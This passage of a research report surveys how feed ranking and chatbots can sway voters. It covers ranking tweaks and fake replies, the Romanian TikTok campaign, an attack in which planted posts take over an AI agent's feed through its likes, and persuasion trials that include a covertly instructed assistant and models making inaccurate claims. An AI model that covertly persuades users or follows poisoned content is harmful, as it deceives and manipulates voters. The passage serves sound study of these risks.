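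Outsiders can at least save a model's answers while the model is still available. Timoneda could compare the two versions of Grok only because the February conversations had been saved, as Grok 3 is no longer available.

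## Steering what recommendation systems show

A provider can favor a candidate on a social media feed by changing the order of posts, without altering them, writing its own messages, or training a model to argue for anyone. A post that criticizes the candidate will lose most of its readers if it drops from second place to two-hundredth, although anyone who looks for it can still find it.

### How a small change reverses the order

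The weighted sum that orders posts on X and similar feeds has this form:

score = (weight of a like × probability of a like) + (weight of a reply × probability of a reply) + …

Suppose a like has a weight of 1 and a reply a weight of 10. Post A praises a candidate's housing record, and the model predicts a 10 percent chance that a user will like it and a 1 percent chance that they will reply. Post B criticizes the same record, and the predicted chances are 4 percent for a like and 2 percent for a reply. The table shows three ways to put A ahead of B.

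| Change | Score of post A | Score of post B | Shown first |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 + 10 × 0.01 = 0.20 | 0.04 + 10 × 0.02 = 0.24 | B |
| The provider secretly multiplies A's score by 1.3 | 1.3 × 0.20 = 0.26 | 0.24 | A |
| The provider lowers the reply weight to 5 | 0.10 + 5 × 0.01 = 0.15 | 0.04 + 5 × 0.02 = 0.14 | A |
| An outsider raises A's expected reply rate to 1.6 percent | 0.10 + 10 × 0.016 = 0.26 | 0.24 | A |

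The multiplier is the crudest method, and an employee who saw it in the code would know its purpose. Any reply weight below 6 puts A first, and lowering the weight would be much easier to defend because the provider could truthfully describe it as a way to reduce arguments. The change would still help whichever side's posts attract likes rather than disputes.

An outsider can't edit the formula but can influence the predictions. If 10,000 people have seen post A and the model simply uses its past reply rate, 60 fake replies on top of the first 100 are enough to raise its rank. With likes alone, the outsider would need 600. Real models use many more signals and may discount accounts that look fake. But once the post ranks higher, real users see and react to it, and the fake replies become less important.

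### Experiments that changed real feeds

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that ranking can affect people's attitudes, from a field experiment on X during the 2024 US presidential campaign. The 1,256 American participants installed a browser extension that let the researchers change their feeds without X's cooperation. The extension sent each participant's "For You" feed to the researchers' server, where a language model scored political posts on eight attitudes, including hostility toward the other party and support for undemocratic practices, and flagged posts that expressed at least four of them. The feeds were unchanged for the first three days. For the next week, the extension moved flagged posts far down the feed for one group and added more of them for another. Each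 group had its own control group.

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (2024), a preprint, reports feelings toward the opposing party on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Participants who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.11 points warmer than their control group, and those who saw more were 2.48 points colder than theirs. Both effects are small and uncertain, with 95 percent confidence intervals of 0.15 to 4.06 and −4.79 to −0.17. The researchers compare each shift to about three years of change in partisan hostility in the US, which makes it sound larger than two points out of 100.

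The change was also hard to notice. About 74 percent of participants reported no impact on their experience of X. Time on the site, likes and reposts did not change detectably, so a provider might not notice a similar change in its ordinary business figures. The extension added only about 11 hostile posts a day, while participants viewed an average of 158.

A second experiment on X tested the platform's own ranking. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 US users to the algorithmic feed or to a chronological feed of accounts they followed, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Among the quarter who had previously used the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm moved opinions on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations (a standard deviation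 is the typical spread of answers among the people studied). For example, 25.2 percent of those who switched considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6 percent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Among those who had previously used the algorithmic feed, switching it off had no detectable effect on political attitudes, even though this group was three times as large.

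The researchers also compared what the two feeds showed. Conservative posts were about 20 percent more likely to appear in the algorithmic feed, and liberal posts 3 percent more likely. Posts from political activists appeared 27 percent more often, while posts from news organizations appeared 58 percent less often. Posts in the algorithmic feed had almost five times as many likes as those in the other feed, so the slant could be a by-product of favoring popular posts and doesn't show that anyone at X chose a political direction. Gauthier and colleagues also cite research that found the platform's algorithm favored right-wing content years before Elon Musk bought the company.

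Earlier experiments had suggested that feed ranking hardly mattered for political attitudes. During the 2020 US election, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, worked with Meta to move consenting Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds for three months. The users spent much less time on the platforms and saw different content, but their political attitudes did not change detectably. Other experiments in the same project reduced reshared posts or posts from like-minded sources, also without changing attitudes, according to the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*

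### Why the results differ

Neither the Meta experiment nor the newer study of X found an effect from switching an algorithm off, so the two agree more than their headlines suggest. Gauthier and colleagues attribute this to the accounts people follow. X users who switched to the algorithm began following more conservative activists. If they had then returned to a chronological feed, it would have contained 60 percent more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of users who never switched. Facebook users in 2020 had already spent years with an algorithm, so turning it off for three months could not undo its influence on whom they followed.

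Another possible explanation is that the users of the two feeds already differed. People on X's chronological feed had chosen it over the default, and they were older and better educated than other users. The effect persisted when the researchers adjusted for such differences, but these users may also have differed in ways that no survey measured. The effect also appeared mainly among Republicans and independents. The 0.12 figure may therefore not apply to all X users.

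The results also depend on what the researchers changed. A chronological feed alters many things at once, and some of the effects may cancel out. On Facebook, it showed people more political and untrustworthy content but less uncivil language. Piccardi and colleagues changed only the number of hostile posts, cutting it by 91 percent in one group. This may be why they found an effect on feelings toward the other party after one week, while Gauthier and colleagues found none after seven weeks. Piccardi and colleagues also surveyed people the day after the experiment ended, so the effect may have faded soon afterward.

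The platform and the period probably contributed as well. Piccardi and colleagues recruited people who regularly saw political posts, a few months before an election, and about a third of what these participants viewed was political. A political ranking rule would affect fewer posts in a feed with less political content.

Someone steering a feed for a candidate would probably make a narrow change, as Piccardi and colleagues did, rather than switch the whole algorithm on or off. None of these experiments secretly promoted posts that favored one candidate, so their results can't be used to estimate an effect on votes. Researchers could test such promotion with a browser extension, without a platform's permission. Tucker and Allen (2025), in *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media*, note that platforms rarely cooperate with such work. But the extension Piccardi and colleagues used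 changed X only in a desktop browser, and they had to take the extra hostile posts from other participants' feeds because they couldn't search all of X.

### TikTok and Romania's annulled election

The best-known case of outsiders trying to influence a feed during a national election is Romania's 2024 presidential race. Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate whom pollsters had hardly noticed, won the first round on November 24 with 23 percent of the vote. The Constitutional Court annulled the result twelve days later.

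*The Great Data Standoff* (2025) describes three methods. A network of coordinated accounts produced fake engagement, which made TikTok recommend Georgescu in its search suggestions. Small-scale influencers took part in at least one undisclosed campaign. Supporters amplified political content with virtual gifts, which viewers can send during livestreams. More than 25,000 accounts participated, according to Romanian intelligence documents described by Šlerka and Stănoiu (2024). VSquare reports that real activists, who coordinated on Telegram and Discord, also took part.

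Viewers knew whose video they were watching but not who had paid for it, and some of the influencers may not have known who paid either. According to a presentation published by the European Digital Media Observatory, EDMO (2025), the influencers received between 390 lei (about 80 euros) and 1,000 euros per post. They worked from scripts about an "ideal candidate," and a payment platform called FameUp put the money in virtual wallets that did not show where it came from.

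Georgescu's hashtag had 782 million views between September and December, or about 40 per Romanian resident. But that period includes the weeks after the vote, when he was widely covered in the news, and a view can come from a bot, a repeat visitor or someone abroad. It is also unknown how many of the views resulted from fake engagement.

Two years later, the evidence of undeclared campaign spending is stronger than the evidence of Russian influence. In November 2026, the nationalist party AUR published a report on the annulment, and Romania's presidency responded by restating the court's three grounds: opaque use of digital technology and social media algorithms, unlabeled election advertising, and a candidate who declared no spending despite wide exposure (Rachieru, 2026, *Presidential Administration responds to AUR report*). The presidency acknowledged that the court's evidence was incomplete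 when it ruled, but said later checks had confirmed it. Three days afterward, President Nicușor Dan said the annulment was about undeclared campaign spending and not Russian influence (Popescu, 2026, *VIDEO Nicușor Dan*).

Dan's statement concerns the legal grounds and doesn't rule out Russian involvement. Romania Insider's *Romania reportedly holds hard evidence of Russian interference in 2024 presidential elections* cites a report by the French outlet Mediapart that Russia's foreign intelligence service had run the operation since 2023, at first for a different candidate. But VSquare wrote that nobody had been able to prove the Russian influence that Romania's secret services had suggested. The French agency VIGINUM studied the TikTok campaign, and Ernst's *French institute VIGINUM releases report on digital interference in Romania's presidential elections* adds that companies with ties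 to Ukraine had paid some of the pro-Georgescu influencers. The techniques are therefore much better established than the organizer's identity.

How many votes the campaign won is even less certain. The presidency considers it evident that the distortion affected the outcome, because Georgescu was polling at 3 percent two weeks before he won 23 percent of the vote. Other accounts put his earlier support at 5 percent or below 1 percent, so his starting point is unclear. The rise combines the effects of fake engagement, paid influencers, genuine enthusiasm and any errors in the polls. It is far larger than any effect in the experiments on X, but the situations are not comparable, because American X users already had opinions about Trump, while many Romanians may have been just learning that Georgescu was running.

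TikTok has the data for a better estimate. It could remove the reactions of the accounts it has identified as fake, run its ranking again on the stored data, and count how many fewer people would have seen each video. The result would be a minimum, because the data would still include reactions from real users who joined in only because the videos had become popular. In December 2024, the European Commission opened an investigation that covers manipulation of TikTok's recommendation system, according to SCL's *European Commission opens formal proceedings against TikTok on election risks* (2024). The Commission was still requesting evidence from the company in October 2026, according to DailyBusiness.ro's *Comisia Europeană anchetează TikTok în contextul alegerilor din România* (2026).

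### Language models that rank feeds, and agents that read them

A language model can rank posts by what they mean. Before, someone who wanted to bury criticism of a candidate needed a list of keywords or accounts, and critics could avoid the keywords. The language model in Piccardi and colleagues' experiment detected hostility in posts on any political subject, and delayed the feed by only about three seconds when a participant first opened it. A provider could use the same method to reduce hostility, as the researchers did, or change the instruction to lower the rank of posts that make a candidate look dishonest.

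Some users also let AI agents, which are assistants that can act on a user's behalf, run their social media accounts. An agent's likes affect what the feed shows next, both to the agent and to its owner. Xing, He and Li (2026), in *The Like Trap*, tested whether an outsider could use those likes to take over a feed. Their simulated feed compares each post with the user's profile and with the posts the user recently liked:

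score = similarity to the profile × (1 + average similarity to recently liked posts)

Suppose the least relevant ordinary post in the feed has a similarity of 0.80 to the user's profile. A planted post with a similarity of 0.65 would not appear at first. But the outsider has also planted posts closer to the user's interests, and the agent has liked several of them. The planted post has a similarity of 0.95 to these liked posts, while the ordinary post has a similarity of only 0.56. The planted post now scores 0.65 × 1.95 = 1.27 and the ordinary post 0.80 × 1.56 = 1.25, so the planted post appears. If the agent likes it too, an even less relevant planted post can appear next.

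This can't continue indefinitely. Xing and colleagues show that if an ordinary post needs a similarity of at least c, the similarity of planted posts can't fall below c / (2 − c²). If c is 0.80, the limit is 0.59. On a large platform with many posts that closely fit the user's interests, c would be higher. If c is 0.95, the limit is 0.87, which leaves an outsider much less room to move the user from gardening to a candidate for governor.

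The researchers ran the attack against agents with 50 user profiles. Each feed drew on 2,000 ordinary posts and 200 planted ones. The planted posts were divided into five stages, each less similar to the profile than the one before. In each of 400 rounds, an agent saw ten posts and could like any of them. Across six models, posts from the last stage took an average of 179 to 247 rounds to fill half of the feed. Between 48 and 68 of the 200 planted posts were too unlike the profile to qualify for the feed on their own but became candidates because of the agents' likes. OpenClaw, a real open-source agent, also ended up with a large share of planted posts in its feed.

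The attack worked whether or not an agent favored planted posts. GPT-5.4 liked them more often than ordinary posts, while GPT-5.4-nano and DeepSeek V4 Pro liked both about equally. The agents only had to like some posts that matched their profiles. The same loop could presumably work on people, but few would refresh a feed 400 times in one sitting, which an agent can do cheaply.

The attack would be very hard to scale for political use. The outsider must know each user's profile and write posts to fit it, so reaching 10,000 users with 200 posts each would take two million posts, unless many users had similar interests. The simulated feed also did not account for popularity, the age of posts or other users' reactions, all of which could push planted posts out of a real feed. The study measured what agents saw and liked, but not whether political posts changed the advice agents gave their owners.

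The agents in the main tests had no memory, and the researchers restarted OpenClaw's session every round. An agent with memory might detect that its feed had become repetitive, but it might also store a claim from a planted post, just as assistants stored claims from planted documents in Pulipaka and colleagues' tests. An attack through a feed can fail at an additional stage, though, because the outsider first has to get the agent to see the post.

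### Compared with an assistant

A feed can show political posts to people who never ask an assistant about politics and so would not be affected by a memory planted in one. It can also introduce voters to an unknown candidate, as TikTok's did in Romania, whereas voters usually have to know about a race before they ask an assistant about it. But each post gets little attention because it competes with dozens of others that day, while an assistant's answer may be the only thing a voter reads on the question.

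Posts also have visible authors, which helped investigators reconstruct much of the Romanian campaign. The ranking is harder to inspect. A voter who reads an attack on a candidate can check who posted it but can't tell why it appeared above a news report, how many of its likes are real, or whether the provider raised its ranking score.

Agents could remove some of this protection. If an agent summarizes the feed for its owner, the owner may get the claim without the author's name, the suspicious comments or the chance to scroll past.

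## How far a conversation with a chatbot changes political views

A chatbot can hold a voter's attention on one political question for ten minutes, which a post in a feed almost never does. Several large trials have tested what happens when a chatbot spends that time arguing for one side. In nearly all of them, the chatbot argues its case openly throughout the conversation.

### The standard trial

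Participants first rate their agreement with a political statement, usually on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assign each person to one of two groups. People in the treatment group chat with a model that has instructions to win them over to a particular position. People in the control group chat about something unrelated to politics, or don't chat at all. Afterward, everyone rates the statement again:

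persuasive effect = average final rating in the treatment group − average final rating in the control group

If the control group's average ends at 50 and the treatment group's at 59, the effect is 9 percentage points. That difference may come from everyone moving a little or from a few people moving a lot, so it doesn't mean that 9 percent of people changed sides.

The largest set of trials is by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Between December 2024 and May 2025, they had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Participants could leave after two exchanges and still get paid, but the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes. The average effect on participants' views was 9.4 points.

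Some of that effect doesn't require a conversation. Talking with GPT-4o changed participants' views 41 percent more than reading a 200-word persuasive message it wrote. The difference was about 3 points, which implies that the message alone had an effect of about 7 points. An earlier and smaller study, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025), found no clear advantage for interactive messages over a generic one.

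### What makes a model more persuasive

Hackenburg and colleagues found that a chatbot's training and instructions affected its persuasiveness more than the model's size or the amount of data it had about voters.

In one kind of post-training, researchers built a second model that predicted how much each possible reply would change a person's mind. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one this model scored highest. This raised the persuasive effect of the open models tested by 2.3 points on average. The effect of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, rose from about 6 points to about 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Training a model to imitate earlier successful conversations had no detectable effect. Across all the methods, post-training increased persuasiveness by up to 51 percent.

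Instructions on how to persuade increased a chatbot's effect on political views by up to 27 percent. One study compared eight prompts, including instructions to tell stories or appeal to the listener's moral values. The most effective was an instruction to present many facts and pieces of evidence, which had an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points for an instruction only to be as persuasive as possible.

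Model size mattered less than post-training. A tenfold increase in training compute was associated with a gain of 1.6 points, while two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their post-training were 3.5 points apart. Personalization added 0.4 points on average, even when the model knew a participant's age, party and reasons for their opinion. Argyle and colleagues also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than generic ones.

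These results suggest that a large-scale persuasion campaign would not need personal data on every voter, because a generic argument works almost as well as a tailored one. A state or fringe group also would not need a commercial provider's permission, since it could train a small open model itself.

### Candidates and campaign videos

Opinions about candidates moved less than opinions about issues, at least in the United States. In a study published in Nature in December 2025, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues assigned 2,306 Americans a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 presidential election (Scimex, *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?*). In conversations about policy, the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 2.3 points toward Trump, according to Science in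 Poland. The researchers ran the same kind of trial in Canada and Poland before the 2025 elections, and the average shift there was ten points, according to Smithsonian magazine.

*Chatbots can meaningfully shift political opinions, studies find* (Myers and Rosenbluth, 2025) reports that about one in ten participants in Canada and Poland went from not supporting the chatbot's candidate to supporting them, compared with one in 25 in the United States. One possible reason for the smaller American effect is that most Americans had made up their minds about Trump years earlier. David Rand, a senior member of the research team, cautioned in The Star's *Studies* (2025) that "voting intentions aren't the same as actual votes." The chatbots worked for both sides, so a campaign would lose much of its advantage if its opponent used one too.

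Myers and Rosenbluth report that a conversation was about four times as persuasive as television ads from recent presidential elections, but the figures for the ads came from earlier experiments with other participants. Chen, Kalla and Le made a more direct comparison in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026). In August 2025, they randomly assigned Americans to watch an unrelated video, watch a 30-to-60-second campaign video in favor of in-state college tuition for illegal immigrants, or discuss the subject with a chatbot that argued for it. The campaign video raised the share of people who supported the policy by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots raised it by 20.3.

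The chatbots were therefore about one and a half times as persuasive as the video, not four times. They also took much more of each participant's time, so their advantage is per person, not per minute. The chatbots had a larger advantage in a second comparison, on the minimum wage, at 13.6 points to 5.9. But a technical fault had replaced the video with a blank page, so the researchers adapted the 5.9 figure from an earlier study.

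Chen and colleagues tested newer models in November 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest overall effect (18.7 points), followed by GPT-5 (15.6), Gemini 3 (14.7) and Grok 4 (11.8). The margins of error overlap, but Claude also came first and Grok generally last in August. The models almost never refused to argue for their assigned side, though in the second experiment the researchers found one conversation in which Claude discussed both sides instead.

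### Expert humans

A chatbot is also more persuasive than people who persuade for a living, at least in writing. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, paired British participants with either a human or a model, without telling them which. The models moved opinions by about 13 points. Ordinary online workers moved them by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, and the winners of a persuasion tournament by 7.2. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved them by 8.3 points after about eight hours of paid research on issues they had chosen themselves.

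Forty-three of the debaters then had eight hours of coaching with a tool that showed them what the AI would have written at any point in their old conversations. They improved by about one point, which could be chance, and the AI still beat them by 4.1 points. The AI normally wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers cut the AI's messages to the debaters' length and delayed its replies to match their speed, it tied with the coached debaters.

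### Why it works

Most of this evidence fits the explanation that chatbots persuade people by making many relevant claims quickly. In the 2025 trials, each additional checkable claim was associated with a 0.3-point gain in persuasion. In the contest with human experts, the unrestricted AI made about 37 such claims per conversation and the slowed AI made about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasive effect.

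That last figure is not conclusive, because it comes from 13 averages and nobody randomly assigned the number of claims. Slowing the AI was a proper experiment, but it changed the length and speed of the messages as well as their content. The slowed AI made 25 fewer claims and shifted views by 4.2 points less, a loss of about 0.17 points per claim. This is little more than half the earlier estimate and may mean that each further claim adds less than the one before.

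Several other explanations do worse:

- **Length.** When Hackenburg and colleagues compared claims and words in the same analysis, claims were more closely linked to persuasion. The slowed AI's conversations also had almost as many exchanges as the unrestricted AI's.
- **Warmth.** Participants rated the slowed AI almost 12 points lower on the strength of its arguments and on how much they had learned, but only 6 to 7 points lower on how much they enjoyed the conversation and felt understood. Warmth may still contribute something.
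- **Confident wording.** The AI used fewer exaggerated or emphatic words than the human persuaders did.
- **Personalization.** Its effect was far too small to explain the AI's lead.

Lin and colleagues tested how much a chatbot's persuasiveness depends on facts by telling it not to use any. According to Myers and Rosenbluth, this instruction reduced its persuasiveness by about half in one trial. Chen and colleagues object that such an instruction might make a model worse at conversation in general.

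Their own results are the main evidence against the explanation. They reused the instruction that had worked best in the 2025 trials, which was to present facts, and it helped some models but hurt others. The table shows the results from November 2025, in percentage points.

| Model | Simple instruction to persuade | Instruction to use facts and evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
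| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

Most of these differences are within the margin of error, but GPT-5's drop is large, and GPT-4.1 had shown a smaller one in August. In a separate analysis of 4,790 conversations, using named sources and numbers had no clear link to persuasion. Urging the participant to act, for example by calling a state representative, had the strongest link. But the chatbots may have done this mostly with people who already agreed with them, so the urging could be a result of persuasion rather than its cause.

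The two sets of findings conflict less than they seem to. Chen and colleagues rated how prominent sources and numbers were but did not count claims, and a model can make many claims without citing anything. They also studied only two familiar American issues, and participants may already have heard most of the facts about them. The number of claims is probably a major cause of chatbots' persuasiveness, but telling a model to use more facts doesn't reliably make it more persuasive.

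Even if the explanation is right, it doesn't show how the claims persuade people. Each claim may persuade a listener a little, or a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that a particular person finds convincing. People may also assume that a long list means a strong case, without thinking about any item on it. Hackenburg and colleagues say their data can't distinguish between these possibilities.

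### Persuasion and accuracy

Models prompted or trained in ways that make them produce more claims also get a larger share of them wrong. In the 2025 trials, 81 percent of the models' claims were accurate, according to an AI fact-checker whose ratings closely matched those of professionals on a sample. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, its share of accurate claims fell from 78 to 62 percent. The post-training that made open models more persuasive lowered their accuracy by 2.2 percentage points. With the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions, the estimated persuasive effect rose to 15.9 points, and almost 30 percent of the claims were inaccurate.

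False claims don't seem to make a chatbot more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues instructed one model to make up information, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. A model may use bad evidence only because it has run out of good evidence. In principle, a campaign could therefore get most of the persuasive effect with true statements alone.

People are bad at noticing when a persuader makes false claims. In the 2026 contest with experts, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relationship to whether participants thought their partner had lied. The newer models varied widely in accuracy, and some were more accurate than the human persuaders. In the Nature study, chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones. Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai, commentators quoted in Nature Asia (2025),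 point out that this happened even though the models were instructed to remain truthful.

### From opinions to actions

A campaign needs people to act, and the techniques that change opinions may not be the best ones for that. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults, in which chatbots tried to get people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear weapons and voting reform. Signing required entering a name and email address on the petition's website. The conversations raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

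The chatbot versions that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Presenting facts about the issue was among the most effective ways to change opinions, but it was the least effective of eight strategies for getting signatures, at 16.2 points. A chatbot that could combine all the strategies did best, at 23.7 points. One experiment had only 15 versions and the other had eight, so the researchers could have missed a moderate relationship between opinions and actions. But they also found that opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the additional signatures came mostly from people who already did.

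A chatbot might therefore be more useful for mobilizing supporters than for converting opponents. People who click a campaign's "Summarize with AI" button, for instance, might be easy to persuade to act. But signing a petition takes only a minute or so, and none of these experiments measured whether people voted.

### How long the change lasts

The effect of these conversations on people's opinions fades over time. One month after talking with GPT-4o in the 2025 trials, participants retained 36 to 42 percent of the original effect. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people from the contest between AI and human persuaders, usually about ten months after their conversations. Among the 2,782 who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

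The remaining effect of 1.9 points is uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.4 to 3.3. That some effect remained makes it less likely that participants had only been telling the researchers what they wanted to hear. Because the effect declines, a conversation in October is much more useful to a campaign than one in January. It is unknown whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect.

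The other trials provide less evidence about whether the effects last. Many participants in the Nature study still felt persuaded a month later, according to Scientific American. Chen and colleagues measured opinions only right after the conversation. In a separate experiment by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, a chatbot was much better than professional canvassers at getting people to donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. When participants made a new donation decision four and a half months later, neither the chatbot nor the canvassers had a detectable effect.

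### What weakens the effect

Chatbots persuade people less when people suspect them of taking sides. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some participants first read that ChatGPT's training data favored the opposing party's sources. The strongest version of this message also showed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party. It reduced persuasion by 28 percent, and the share of people who completely reversed their view fell from 34 to 22 percent.

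The participants who saw that message still engaged with the chatbot, writing more and arguing back more. But ChatGPT was defending the mainstream view among economists, so the message helped people keep their mistaken beliefs. A politician who calls an assistant biased could make voters resist accurate corrections as well as manipulation.

A neutral warning may have fewer side effects. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) showed some participants a short text before the conversation. It explained that someone can instruct a language model to persuade or manipulate, and that the model may emphasize one side of an issue. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, the warning reduced opinion change by 48 percent (confidence interval roughly 37 to 60 percent). Also telling participants which side the chatbot would argue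 for made no clear difference. The warning did not significantly reduce general trust in AI.

The 48 percent figure depends partly on the method used to combine the results, which was to average the percentage reductions for each topic. The warning prevented about 2 points of change, while opinions in the control groups moved by 8.4 points on average, which amounts to a reduction of about a quarter. The warning does help, but the size of its effect is less certain than the 48 percent figure suggests.

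Lessons about how AI works may help as well. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) reports that a 15-minute exercise, in which people play a model in training, made them less susceptible to persuasive AI. Neither their self-reported knowledge of AI nor their trust in it explained the improvement, so it is unclear which part of the exercise worked.

Timing is a practical problem for all of these measures. Participants saw the warning immediately before a conversation that the researchers knew would be persuasive. A campaign that builds its own chatbot has little reason to display a warning, and a general warning that people see every day may lose its effect. Orchinik and Rand also did not test whether their text, like the message about political bias, makes people resist accurate information.

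### Paid conversations and voluntary ones

In all the large trials, researchers recruited people for a survey and had them talk to a persuasive chatbot. In the Nature study, the participants knew that it would try to change their minds. They stayed for nine minutes when they could have left earlier, which suggests that many people find such conversations interesting, but these participants had already agreed to take part. Ethan Porter, who studies disinformation at George Washington University, told Myers and Rosenbluth that outside an experiment it will be "very hard to persuade people even to engage with these chatbots."

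The chatbots in the trials also had instructions to argue for one side throughout. A provider could give a popular assistant the same instructions, and a campaign could build its own chatbot with them. A planted memory or web page usually changes only part of an answer, so its effect is probably closer to that of the 200-word message than that of a full debate, and may be even smaller.

An eight-week field experiment has since compared overt with covert persuasion. The survey trials can't show how often people would start a political conversation with a chatbot on their own, or who would do so. Those who did might mostly be people who enjoy arguing about politics and already have firm opinions, while the undecided voters a campaign most wants to reach use the assistant for other tasks, such as finding recipes.

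## Covert persuasion in ordinary use and the arithmetic of scale

An assistant can also slip political arguments into conversations about other things, so users don't have to agree to a debate. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested how well this works. They built an assistant, gave it to thousands of registered voters in the summer of 2026, and secretly instructed it to argue about universal basic income, a regular, unconditional government payment to everyone.

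### The eight-week trial

The researchers emailed nearly five million voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. The assistant ran on DeepSeek V3.2 or Claude Sonnet 5 and offered web search, voice conversations and file uploads, like commercial products. People who already used another assistant could bring a document describing their preferences. For the first four weeks, participants were paid for tasks such as planning trips, so that they would get used to the assistant and come to trust it.

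The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 active users into three groups for eight weeks:

- **Covert persuasion (1,422 people).** A hidden instruction told the assistant to argue against each person's existing view of basic income. When a conversation already touched on jobs, taxes, automation or poverty, the assistant could add one or two sentences of argument, at most once per conversation. If no opening arose, it was to leave the subject alone.
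- **Control (1,106 people).** The assistant had no such instruction.
- **Overt persuasion (632 people).** These participants used the ordinary assistant for eight weeks, and then had one conversation in the final survey with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

Velez and colleagues chose basic income, an issue on which persuasion should be easy. Politicians rarely discuss it, so few Americans have firm opinions, and it is relevant to many everyday conversations about money and work. AI companies might also have a motive to promote it as a response to unemployment caused by AI.

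Covert persuasion moved attitudes toward the assistant's side by 0.034 standard deviations (SD), or about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The single overt conversation moved them by 0.36 SD, or about 0.49 points. The researchers also treated one survey question, on a payment of $1,500 a month, as a hypothetical referendum. Covert persuasion shifted the vote by 1 percentage point and the overt conversation by 21.

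The covert effect is barely distinguishable from zero. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from just below zero to 0.069 SD, and it is statistically significant only because the researchers had registered a one-sided test, which checks for movement in one direction. The interval for the referendum question is wider, from −1.6 to 3.7 points. Seven weekly surveys during the trial showed no detectable effect in any week and no sign that it was growing.

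The timing of the surveys favored the overt conversation. Participants answered immediately after it, while some people in the covert group had not read an argument about basic income for weeks. Opinion changes in the survey trials faded considerably within a month, so the tenfold gap might have narrowed with time. The researchers had planned another survey four weeks later but canceled it because the covert effect was so small.

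### Why the covert arguments did so little

The assistant mentioned basic income in only about 3.4 percent of the covert group's conversations, and 40 percent of the group never saw a mention. After five weeks, only a third of the group had encountered the subject, so the researchers added an economics story to every user's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. They estimate that reaching 60 percent would have taken 11 more weeks without these features.

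The effect on people who did receive an argument can be estimated by dividing the effect on the whole group by the share who received one because of the hidden instruction:

effect among those exposed = 0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 SD

The researchers' more exact figure is 0.068 SD. They divide by 0.51 rather than 0.60 because the assistant sometimes mentioned basic income without arguing its assigned side, and because the calculation covers only people who answered the final survey. If lack of exposure alone explained the small effect, this figure would be close to the 0.36 SD from the overt conversation. It is about a fifth of that, so the arguments must also have been weak, or their effect must have worn off.

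Both are likely. The sentences that named basic income came to a median of 54 words per covert conversation, compared with 212 in the overt one. Additional short mentions didn't seem to make people more persuaded. The third of participants whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings received an average of 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for the bottom third, but were no more persuaded. The estimated effect of receiving an argument was 0.14 SD among people who had talked about a suitable subject within a day of the final survey, and 0.087 SD among those who had done so within a week. This suggests that the effect fades quickly, though people who happened to discuss money just before the survey may differ from the others.

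A hidden instruction had a larger effect when the user was already discussing the subject. In a pilot before the main trial, the researchers paid participants to talk with the assistant about social media. For half of them, the assistant secretly argued that social media is good for mental health and steered its web searches toward supporting evidence. For the other half, it gave a balanced account. The two groups' attitudes differed by 0.17 SD that week and by 0.10 SD three weeks later. After nine weeks the difference was 0.03 SD, which could be due to chance.

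The pilot resembles real use more closely than the main trial does, where a voter asks an assistant about a candidate and gets a slanted answer. Its effect was about half that of the overt conversation and five times that of the covert arguments about basic income. But the subject was different, and the participants raised it because the researchers paid them to.

### What users noticed

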